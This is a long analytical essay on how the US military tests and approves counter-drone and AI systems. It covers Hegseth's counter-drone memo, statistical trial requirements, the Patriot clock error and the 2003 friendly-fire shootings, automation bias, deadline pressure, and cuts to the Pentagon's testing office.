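Hegseth's counter-drone memo is meant to keep the services from wasting time by repeating every test that another service has already done. ExecutiveGov reports that when another service, command or federal agency has already cleared a component, configuration or test result, officials must use that documentation to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. According to the department's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

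Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, will keep technical data, shared hazard assessments and approved safety measures in one place so that the evidence is easier to find, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

But the services do not agree on what counts as enough evidence. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), which a Navy lieutenant wrote before the memo, points out that they have no joint standard for sample sizes, statistical methods or hostile test scenarios, even at comparable levels of risk. If the Air Force has certified a model for monitoring aircraft engines and the Navy wants it for ships' turbines, the certification has no formal standing and the Navy would have to start again. Hegseth's memo addresses this for counter-drone systems by requiring officials to use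 the earlier documents. But if one service accepted 300 trials and another would have wanted 30,000, sharing a certificate leaves the second service relying on the lower standard. It would be safer to share the number of trials, the conditions and every error, so that the next official can repeat the calculation.

Even with a shared standard, officials would have to judge whether old evidence applies in a new place. Suppose nine of the airfields are in a desert and the tenth is on a coast, where half the traffic is naval helicopters, which don't fly at the other nine. The launcher, software and purpose are the same, so an official could reasonably decide that there has been no material change. But the desert trials would provide almost no evidence about how the system handles naval helicopters. Testers could reuse the evidence on things like missile storage and transport aircraft, and concentrate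 the tenth airfield's trials on helicopters.

Courtney also notes that government testers must use data independent of the contractor's training data. A service that wants to check another service's model may first have to relabel its own data, because the services follow different labeling conventions. They could save months by agreeing on common labels.

### Approving a system with conditions

Under the counter-drone memo, officials are to give interim, conditional or time-limited approval when testing supports "low or manageable risk". The department's announcement doesn't define "manageable", but the break-even calculation is one way to define it.

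Suppose the airfields may use the system only during drone warnings. This keeps nine-tenths of the benefit with a tenth of the exposures, so the system breaks even at about one wrong engagement in 3,300 exposures. If an operator also stops nine in ten wrong engagements, the software can decide wrongly about once in 330 exposures and still break even. Showing that the software meets this rate takes 998 trials without a failure, or about ten days on the range.

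Outside warnings, the system would run in shadow operation. The airfields would record about 900 exposures a day and reach 89,871 in roughly 100 days. If the system is good, they could expect to lose about a third of an aircraft because of the ten days of testing, and another third because the system would not act outside warnings for the next 100 days. They could expect to lose three aircraft if the system did nothing until shadow operation ended.

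So the conditions save a great deal of time only if they work. If operators are so busy during an attack that they stop no wrong engagements, the software itself has to meet the full 1 in 3,300. Showing that it does takes 9,985 trials, or about 100 days on the range. An official who approves the system after ten days is relying on the operators for the missing evidence and needs a separate test of how many errors they stop, which the quiet traffic recorded in shadow operation won't provide.

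A time limit on interim approval helps if the system stops when the time runs out. Richard and colleagues also recommend expiry conditions and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. At the airfields, approval could last 100 days, or end sooner after two wrong decisions. If an official can renew it without new evidence, the system can stay in use with less testing than full approval requires.

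The memo also puts pressure on officials who refuse or take too long. Under the original version, a signed explanation for each rejected request must go to the task force. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify the secretary's office. The corrected copy of 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent. She mentions changes only to the handling of legal reviews, so the 30-day rule presumably still applies.

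Thirty days is enough for 3,000 trials on the range or 30,000 in shadow operation, and even 30,000 trials can only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. The rule requires the official to answer by the deadline, but testing can continue after it. The official can refuse the system, or approve it with conditions while the trials continue. According to the department's announcement, the memo does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members, and existing rules on operational use remain in force.

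Requiring reviewers to explain a refusal is useful because it pushes them to name an error rate they would accept and gives commanders specific numbers to dispute. For the airfield system, the signed explanation might read: *We refuse to approve the system for automatic fire at all hours. It made no errors in 3,000 trials, which supports a claim of at most 1 error in 1,000, but the airfields need at most 1 in 30,000. Shadow operation would supply the evidence in about 90 days.*

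The announcement lists no matching requirement for officials to record the risk of acting when they approve a system. A busy official who is unsure about a system therefore has a small incentive to approve it, since refusing means more paperwork and a report to the task force. Requiring the same few lines for approvals would remove that incentive and give the next airfield a record of the risk to reuse, as well as the approval itself.

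## Testing in war conditions with the people who will use the system

An official who lets the airfield system fire after ten days of trials relies on its operators to stop nine in ten of its mistakes. To find out whether they can, testers need to have ordinary crews run the system for as long as they would in a war, amid similar traffic, faults and confusion. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them, had been in service for seven years before it faced those conditions in the Gulf War of 1991.

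### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery defending the air base there never fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer measured time.

When the radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where it will be a moment later and examines only a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears in the gate, the system treats it as a Scud and can engage it. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time, and the error in the time grew as follows:

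1. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers from the moment the crew switched the system on.
2. To convert the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as a third does in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 binary digits, so it dropped the rest.
3. The stored number was therefore too small by about one part in a million, or 2⁻²⁰. This made the calculated time too small by (running time × 2⁻²⁰).
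4. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was 0.3433 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time, in seconds | Shift of the range gate, in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system loses a Scud once the gate has shifted by half its width, which takes about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that distance.

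In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the recorded times of both pulses are too small by the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. Skeel reports that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to help the system handle fast missiles. They needed it in about half a dozen places but missed some, so the computer subtracted a rough time from an accurate one and the full error remained. If Skeel is right (he doesn't name his source), a partial improvement made a harmless error dangerous. Testers might then have found nothing in an endurance test of the original software, and would have had to repeat the test after the change.

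The designers had not expected anyone to run a Patriot for 100 hours. They built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. It was meant to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army generally kept the batteries in fixed positions against Scuds, which fly at about five times the speed of sound. American commanders also declined to attach data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

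The Israelis did use recorders. On 11 February their data reached the Patriot project office in Alabama and showed that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users didn't run their systems that long, but they corrected the software and released it on 16 February. They did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless, although they could easily have done so from the Israeli data, since a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours means a shift of 50 per cent after 20 hours. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

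The usual lesson of Dhahran is that the Army used Patriot in a way nobody had tested, but the repair was also too slow. Engineers took five days to produce the correction, and the Army took another ten to deliver it, a delay officials blamed on arranging transport in wartime. Meanwhile, crews could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. If the Army had told them to do this every eight hours, the radar's range gate would have stayed close to its target.

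Even so, a restart might not have saved the 28 soldiers. It would have let the battery track the Scud and fire, but Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The British Tornado

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main job was again to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) judged that it did this well. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one.

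Two of the 11 engagements by American batteries were therefore mistakes. But coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in an area with about 60 Patriot units, and the Defense Science Board estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the number was two million, Patriot made this error once in a million exposures, a far lower rate than the airfield system needs to break even. At that rate, a test with a few dozen friendly aircraft would probably have found nothing wrong.

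The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. As the pilot began to descend, a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an identification request and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired a missile that killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

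The crew had followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry found eight contributory factors, and most of them arose before that minute began:

- *Classification.* The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria covered the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.
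- *Identification.* Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a simpler one, Mode 1. The battery could ask for Mode 4, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.
- *Communications.* The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
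- *Training.* The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's weapons or to false alarms. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The other factors included rules of engagement that were too weak to catch the mistake and a return route that did not account for the Patriot batteries. There was a procedure for aircraft whose identification equipment had failed, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

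US Central Command put more weight on the aircraft. Its investigators concluded that the failed transponder led the Patriot system to misidentify the Tornado, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That explanation is correct but incomplete. The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting, but Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. A commander who knows that friendly aircraft often fail to reply should expect the system to encounter one that doesn't reply in war.

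### The American F/A-18

The second shooting, in April, killed a US Navy pilot. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how a precaution taken after the first shooting contributed to the second. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootings.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each launch, but they left the batteries in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby. Then a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare, but because the batteries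 were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker and detected the F/A-18 while searching for the missile.

Central Command instead said that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). *Machine Failing* (2024), an academic study of software in military accidents, partly reconciles the accounts by explaining that when Patriot radars close to each other follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce a false missile track. The Defense Science Board warns that there is often too little data to establish exactly what failed.

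A test with one battery and enough aircraft will eventually reveal whether the system mistakes aircraft for missiles, but it will never reveal a false track that comes from several radars working close together, however many aircraft take part.

| Where the failure lay | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Criteria so broad that they fitted a descending jet, and rules of engagement that allowed the crew to fire on it | An automatic mode with few points at which an operator could influence the decision to fire |
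| System | Identification equipment that failed without warning the aircrew | A false missile track |
| Use | Missing codes and communications, a return route planned without regard to the batteries, and training to fire early | Launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic mode, and an order that released them |

Some of these could go in another row. The broad criteria were reasonable for a system that might fight anywhere, but the Army made a mistake by taking the system to Iraq without narrowing them. The F/A-18 incident is hard to blame on one person. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, but Hawley thought this was unfair and that the crews had done what they were trained to do.

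The shootings also made the weapon much less useful to the coalition. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission first. Fortunately, there were no more missiles to stop during the invasion, and the batteries did not fire again.

### How crews came to trust the automatic mode

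Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot defends lower, more crowded airspace. Hawley took part in early studies that found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use that mode.

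The Gulf War changed this, because an operator doesn't have time to carry out every step of engaging a ballistic missile. Crews switched to automatic, the system appeared to work, and they shot down no friendly aircraft. Reports of close calls remained anecdotal. Hawley thinks the Army became complacent. It then reduced both the experience and the training of its crews. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about automation in air defence, and he urged caution on the people developing the system and its training, without success.

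Hawley had predicted trouble, so he has some reason to tell the story as one of ignored warnings. But the Defense Science Board separately found that Patriot was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It said heavy missile attacks would require such a design. In Iraq, the crews instead faced nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights.

A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a system like this, and says an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. But he also says an operator who distrusts the system during a mass attack may be overwhelmed, so he doesn't conclude that crews should approve every shot. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley's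 *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes as a step back from full automation. When it is on, the system fires only after an operator consents, and the crew no longer has to put the launchers on standby.

*Machine Failing* blames the shootings mainly on the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, for postponing most user testing until the end, a practice GAO also criticised in 2025. Hawley recalls an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. *Machine Failing* contrasts this with Air Force developers who worked closely with users on flight-scheduling software and repaired it during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. This is good evidence that involving users can make software faster to fix, although a scheduling error is much easier to undo than a missile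 launch.

Late testing only partly explains what happened in 2003, because testers had already found the problem. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the findings were not added to the crews' training or procedures, so more tests would have helped little unless someone acted on the results.

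### Measuring automation bias

Accidents reveal little about how common automation bias is, because nobody investigates the many times a crew trusts a machine and it is right. In an experiment, researchers can give every participant the same wrong advice and count how many follow it.

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty also made a difference, as did being told that the adviser was highly competent.

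These were members of the public, under much less pressure than a Patriot crew with a minute to decide. Knowing about AI in general is also different from knowing when a particular system fails. But if soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could leave a crew more trusting than no course at all. An army can also train crews to trust a machine, as the US Army did with Patriot. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's of its Aegis system, and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

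To measure the bias in a particular system, testers need a group that works without it:

automation bias = share who accept a wrong recommendation − share who make the same mistake unaided.

Suppose 30 per cent of crews fire at a helicopter when the airfield system wrongly labels it a drone, and 5 per cent fire at it when they have only the radar picture. The wrong label has then raised the rate of firing by 25 percentage points. The testers should also count how often crews reject correct recommendations.

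The same method works for a language model that summarises intelligence for staff officers. Testers could insert one false statement into a summary, such as that a building is empty, then give half the officers the summary alone and half the summary with the model's fluent explanation. If 80 per cent of officers catch the error without the explanation and 60 per cent with it, testers would need about 80 officers in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Even if all five officers in a smaller trial liked the tool, that trial would be nearly useless for detecting the difference.

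### What a user test must contain

If airfield operators stopped all 29 planted errors, the formula for failure-free trials would support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that they stop at least nine in ten. But if one crew faced all 29 in a single morning, they would be expecting more errors by the third, and the test would measure how well people catch mistakes they know are coming.

In a better test, 30 crews, three from each airfield, would each work a full shift with one planted error. Nearly all the traffic should be friendly, as it was over Iraq, with a few real attacks so that doing nothing is also a mistake. The testers could finish within a month, while shadow operation continues. Even if crews stop 95 in 100 errors, there is only about a one in five chance that all 30 would stop theirs, so testers may prefer to use more crews and allow a few misses.

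The crews should be the people who will operate the system, with only the training they will actually get. Hawley argues for testing the system together with its crew and the organisation around it. At the airfields, this means including the control tower, the neighbouring launchers and the radio links. Testers should then take some of these away. In one shift, the identification codes could fail to arrive, and in another, a friendly aircraft's transponder could fail without the pilot knowing. Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board, which wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

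The equipment also has to run for longer in testing than it would in use. A Patriot with the wartime software would have passed an eight-hour test and failed a 24-hour one. An army can't foresee every use, but it can keep a test system running continuously and tell units how long it has run without trouble.

Testers should watch for the workarounds crews use when a system is hard to operate. On the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the captain often ran the steering system in a backup mode because he did not understand some of its automatic functions. *Machine Failing* reports that this mode removed safeguards, and that operators regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. If crews invent a workaround during a test, testers should repeat the test with the workaround in place. If the Army had done this with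 launchers on standby, it might have learned what would happen after an order to make them ready.

Many events that organisers call user tests are closer to demonstrations, and an official can often tell from the test plan and the records:

| Question for the organisers | A realistic test | A demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Who operated the system? | Ordinary crews with the standard training | The contractor's staff, or a picked crew with an engineer beside them |
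| What did the crew know beforehand? | The general situation | When the targets would come, and from where |
| What was in the sky? | Mostly friendly traffic, with some faulty transponders | Mostly targets |
| How long did it run? | At least as long as a unit would run it | An afternoon, with a restart before each event |
| What happened when something went wrong? | The clock kept running and the error went into the record | The organisers stopped, fixed it and started again |
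| What did they report? | Every wrong engagement, missed attack and workaround | Targets hit, and how much the users liked it |

A demonstration can still show that the launcher and radar work together, or help a commander decide whether the system is worth testing. But it is dangerous for an official to treat it as evidence of how crews will perform in a war.

The organisers should also say beforehand which results would make them delay fielding, restrict the system's use or change the training, and who has the authority to order these steps. Testers had found Patriot's misclassification problem before 2003, but crews still went to war without being trained for it. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

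## How deadline pressure removes tests

Testing usually comes near the end of a programme, so if development runs late and the fielding date stays fixed, the testers have less time. Suppose the builders of the airfield system plan six months of development, then three months of shadow operation at all ten airfields. If development takes eight months, only one month of shadow operation is left. Even if the system made no errors in that month, it could still be one that shoots down three friendly aircraft for each one it saves, and nobody would have decided to accept that risk.

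A deadline also affects which tests a programme keeps. A two-day trial against a dozen drones still fits into the last month before the deadline, and it will expose common faults. Tests for rare errors need far more runs, so a programme manager who is short of time is likely to drop them first.

### When speed goes into the monthly report

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including GenAI.mil and Agent Network, each with a single accountable leader. The department's AI office must measure how quickly each project deploys and updates its systems, and these figures are a focus of its monthly reports to the deputy secretary. It must also rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact. The department is to use the 30-day target for deploying new commercial models as a primary criterion for choosing future models.

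If a project leader delays a release by a month to finish a test, the next report will show the delay, but if she skips the test, the report won't show the fault she might have found. Besides speed, the strategy calls for measuring usage and mission impact, and these measures will largely decide funding. But counting users is much easier than measuring impact, and a tool with many users can still give some of them bad advice.

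The argument for these measures is that officials who never have to report delays have little reason to shorten them. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, Hegseth complains of "committee cycles measured in months and years". His complaint is reasonable, since a monthly report to the defense secretary might have shortened the Marines' long wait for mine-resistant trucks. The department could keep this benefit and avoid much of the danger by adding a column to the report for the error rate that each system's tests support.

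The strategy also required users to demonstrate each project within six months, by 9 July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed this deadline and, by mid-August, had said nothing about the projects' status. It had already launched GenAI.mil and Agent Network, so it had something to show. A project leader may have delayed a demonstration to correct a fault, but without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the projects were late because people were being careful or because the technology didn't work.

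### Which tests the law still requires

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a test required by statute, even though the strategy lists testing among its "blockers". Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the law requires operational and live-fire testing. It generally requires a major weapons programme to complete operational testing before full production. In live-fire testing, engineers use real munitions to measure how well a system survives attack or destroys its target.

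But much military AI is not part of a major weapons programme. These laws may never apply to a language model that summarises intelligence or a tool that ranks targets, so most of the rules about testing such systems come from weaker sources.

| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational and live-fire testing of major weapons programmes | Federal law | No |
| AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | NSPM-11, signed by the president | Presumably not |
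| Testing, verification and validation of autonomous weapons | The department's directive 3000.09 | Apparently yes |
| Six tenets of responsible AI | A department memo of 2021 | It hardly needs to, because the tenets are not binding |
| Advice on retraining a model and watching for decline | Mostly supplementary guidance | It hardly needs to, because a programme office can overlook the advice |

"Apparently yes" means that the strategy exempts only statutes, not that the board has waived any test of an autonomous weapon.

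Even critics of the strategy such as Kane and Chaudhry accept that many other requirements should be scrapped. Changing a law can take years. A board that meets every month can scrap an obsolete form in weeks, but there is a danger that it will scrap a useful test just as quickly.

The administration already limits one kind of waiver. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the White House's AI policies. An agency that needs such a company can get a waiver for a defined period of at most one year, and the agency's head must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. The January strategy sets no time limit or reporting rule for waiving a test. Applying the same rule to tests would take very little time, and the report could state what error the test would have found and what will protect people in the meantime.

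NSPM-11 also ordered two documents that could restore some of what the board can remove. One was an update to directive 3000.09, which the defense secretary had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to complete and must review every year after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggested that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. The update might extend the testing rules to planning software that now functions as a targeting system without being called one, or it might loosen those rules.

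The other document is a set of standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI used in national security. The director of national intelligence and the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, had to submit them to the White House by 3 October. That was nearly nine months after the strategy set its 30-day target for new models, so testers were due to get common methods well after the models began to arrive.

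Whether the department delivered either document on time is unconfirmed. NSPM-11 allows for classified versions of the methods and calls for publication only "where appropriate", so a lack of publication would be weak evidence that they were not delivered. The methods could exist without most of the people who build or buy military AI having seen them.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the airfield system makes one error in 3,000 trials on the range. If its builders have to prove that it meets the break-even rate of 1 in 30,000, they will fail, because even 3,000 trials without an error would be far too few to prove it.

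An objector who has to prove that the system is *not* good enough will usually fail too. A system that exactly breaks even has about a 10 per cent chance of making at least one error in 3,000 trials, so one error could easily be bad luck. Two errors would be convincing, because a break-even system has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of making two or more. But a system ten times worse, which would shoot down ten friendly aircraft a month, makes two or more errors in only about 26 per cent of such tests, so about three times in four the objector would be unable to prove that it was dangerous.

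With so little evidence, whichever side has the burden of proof loses. Putting that burden on the builders has a drawback as well, because 3,000 trials would be too few to show that a system is safe even if it errs only once in 100,000 exposures. The airfields would lose 0.7 more aircraft on average for each month without it.

The January strategy puts more of the burden on people who object. Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary. Commands that run exercises without meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. The strategy also directs officials to treat risk trade-offs and other "subjective questions" as if the country were at war. Hegseth's counter-drone memo also requires officials to explain refusals and delays.

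The defence of making reviewers give reasons for refusing a system is that it fairly corrects their earlier incentive to refuse too much. An official who approves a system that later kills someone can expect an investigation, but nobody is likely to investigate an official who spends an extra year reviewing a system that would have saved lives.

The strategy takes the same wartime approach to a language model that drafts letters and to a launcher, but the burden of proof should depend on what happens if the decision to field a system is wrong. Users of a bad letter-drafting model will notice within days and can stop using it, so it makes sense to ask the objector for evidence in that case, but a bad launcher can kill someone before anyone notices the problem.

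### The cuts to the testing office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has overseen operational testing for more than four decades. The services run their own tests, and the office gives guidance and judges whether the weapons work. The office is not part of the service that wants the weapon, so it has less reason than the service to be lenient.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut all functions not required by law and reduce its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Air Force Times, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*). The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut, according to Defense News. GAO's breakdown adds up to only 89, perhaps because it leaves out units that the reorganisation abolished. By January 2026 the number of civilian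 posts had recovered to 45.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. He projected savings of $300 million a year. That is more than $3 million for each post he cut, so salaries can account for only a small part of it. Most of the saving presumably came from contractors, whose support the office had to end within seven days.

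Contractors also managed the office's test data, and GAO found that stopping work on one support contract disrupted access to it for about two months. The office also lost some of the secure rooms where its staff could work on classified programmes.

The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. Even with the shorter list, each remaining civilian post covers about 30 per cent more programmes than before if the office started with 89 posts, and about 80 per cent more if it started with 126.

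The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, or had programmes in fields they didn't know well, or both. They said they lacked expertise in electronic warfare in particular, which is a worrying gap for any AI system that an enemy might jam.

Staff also feared that the services could use the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster, five-year purchasing route, to avoid operational and live-fire testing. The office oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes. Otherwise, a service may be able to avoid a test required by law by choosing a different route, without needing a waiver.

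*Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that the smaller office had missed. That is weak reassurance, because GAO was looking only about a year after the cuts and a smaller office is less likely to find and record a fault. Much of GAO's evidence comes from staff who had just lost many of their colleagues and were unlikely to be neutral, but they know best which test plans they no longer have time to read.

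The cuts may have done some good. GAO says they streamlined some processes, and in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior officials worried about losing independent oversight but accepted that weapons might arrive sooner. The department could measure the gain by comparing how long programmes waited for the office's decisions before and after the cuts. It could also compare the faults that units find in weapons the office still oversees with those in weapons it has dropped. Congress asked for a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, due within 60 days of the passage of its 2026 spending law, but the office had not submitted one by May.

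### What a survey of ten projects can show

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines whether the department follows its own policy on responsible AI. The policy is based on six tenets, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring of systems in use. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions.

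Four of the ten officials who answered said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using it in operations. That is not necessarily bad, since a team that looks for risks should find some. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets.

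The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Four of the ten projects GAO examined had unaligned requirements. If GAO had picked the ten at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share across the whole department would be about 12 to 74 per cent. For the three projects whose staff were unsure about monitoring, it would be about 7 to 65 per cent. But GAO did not pick the projects at random, so the real shares could lie outside even these ranges. The survey therefore does not show that 40 per cent of Pentagon AI ignores the rules.

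A small survey is much better at showing that something happens than at showing how often. People inside the department told auditors that they were building AI systems to requirements that did not match its policy. They seem unlikely to have invented this, since officials have a reason to make their projects look more compliant than they are.

The survey does not show that pressure to field systems caused these gaps. To show that, GAO would need to compare the results with an earlier survey or with similar projects that had no deadlines. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that some of the projects were at an early stage, so an official might reasonably not know yet how monitoring would work. Not knowing becomes less reasonable as a project goes on, because engineers have to build in a way to record what a system does.

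Requirements that don't align with the tenets also don't prove that a system is dangerous, since a careful team could test everything that matters without mentioning the tenets. Other teams could copy the tenets into their requirements and then ignore them.

### Checks that nobody owns

A programme's leader has to explain a missed fielding date, but when a check is missed, it is often unclear who should have done it. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said the Pentagon "often struggles with too little clarity in who is responsible for what". The DoD Office of Inspector General had found the same problem in the department's AI office. The documents meant to define the office's responsibilities were still drafts in June 2024, so other parts of the department did not know exactly what it was in charge of.

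That office's Responsible AI Division is supposed to help projects apply the tenets, but it had filled only three of its ten posts. The division also set up a council for people across the department to solve problems together, but the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Oliverio reports that during this gap, four parts of the department ran into difficulties that closer collaboration could have eased. As of April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

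Officials told GAO that the division had been busy writing urgent guidance on generative AI and was unlikely to fill its empty posts because of a restructuring of the office. These explanations are plausible. A three-person team with an urgent job will naturally postpone work that has no deadline. The council had no charter saying how often to meet, so it broke no rule by not meeting.

The department agreed to write a charter and address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed since the report.

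Kane and Chaudhry find the same weakness in NSPM-11, which makes assurance one of its four pillars but provides no money for it and names no office responsible for it as a whole. NSPM-11 does name the officials who must write the testing methods. Nguyen and Horowitz note that it places accountability for the use of AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. This has an advantage, because the commander who uses a system understands the mission and has troops who will suffer if the system fails. But a commander at an airfield can't check which data a company used to retrain its software, so she depends on someone having checked before the system reached her.

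The rules for buying software do little to identify that person. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. A programme on this route first plans its strategy for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software, then delivers it in repeated releases. Lugo and Davis followed two hypothetical programmes, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the planning stage. Wherever a programme office would have to write a document or make a decision, they judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for what an AI system needs.

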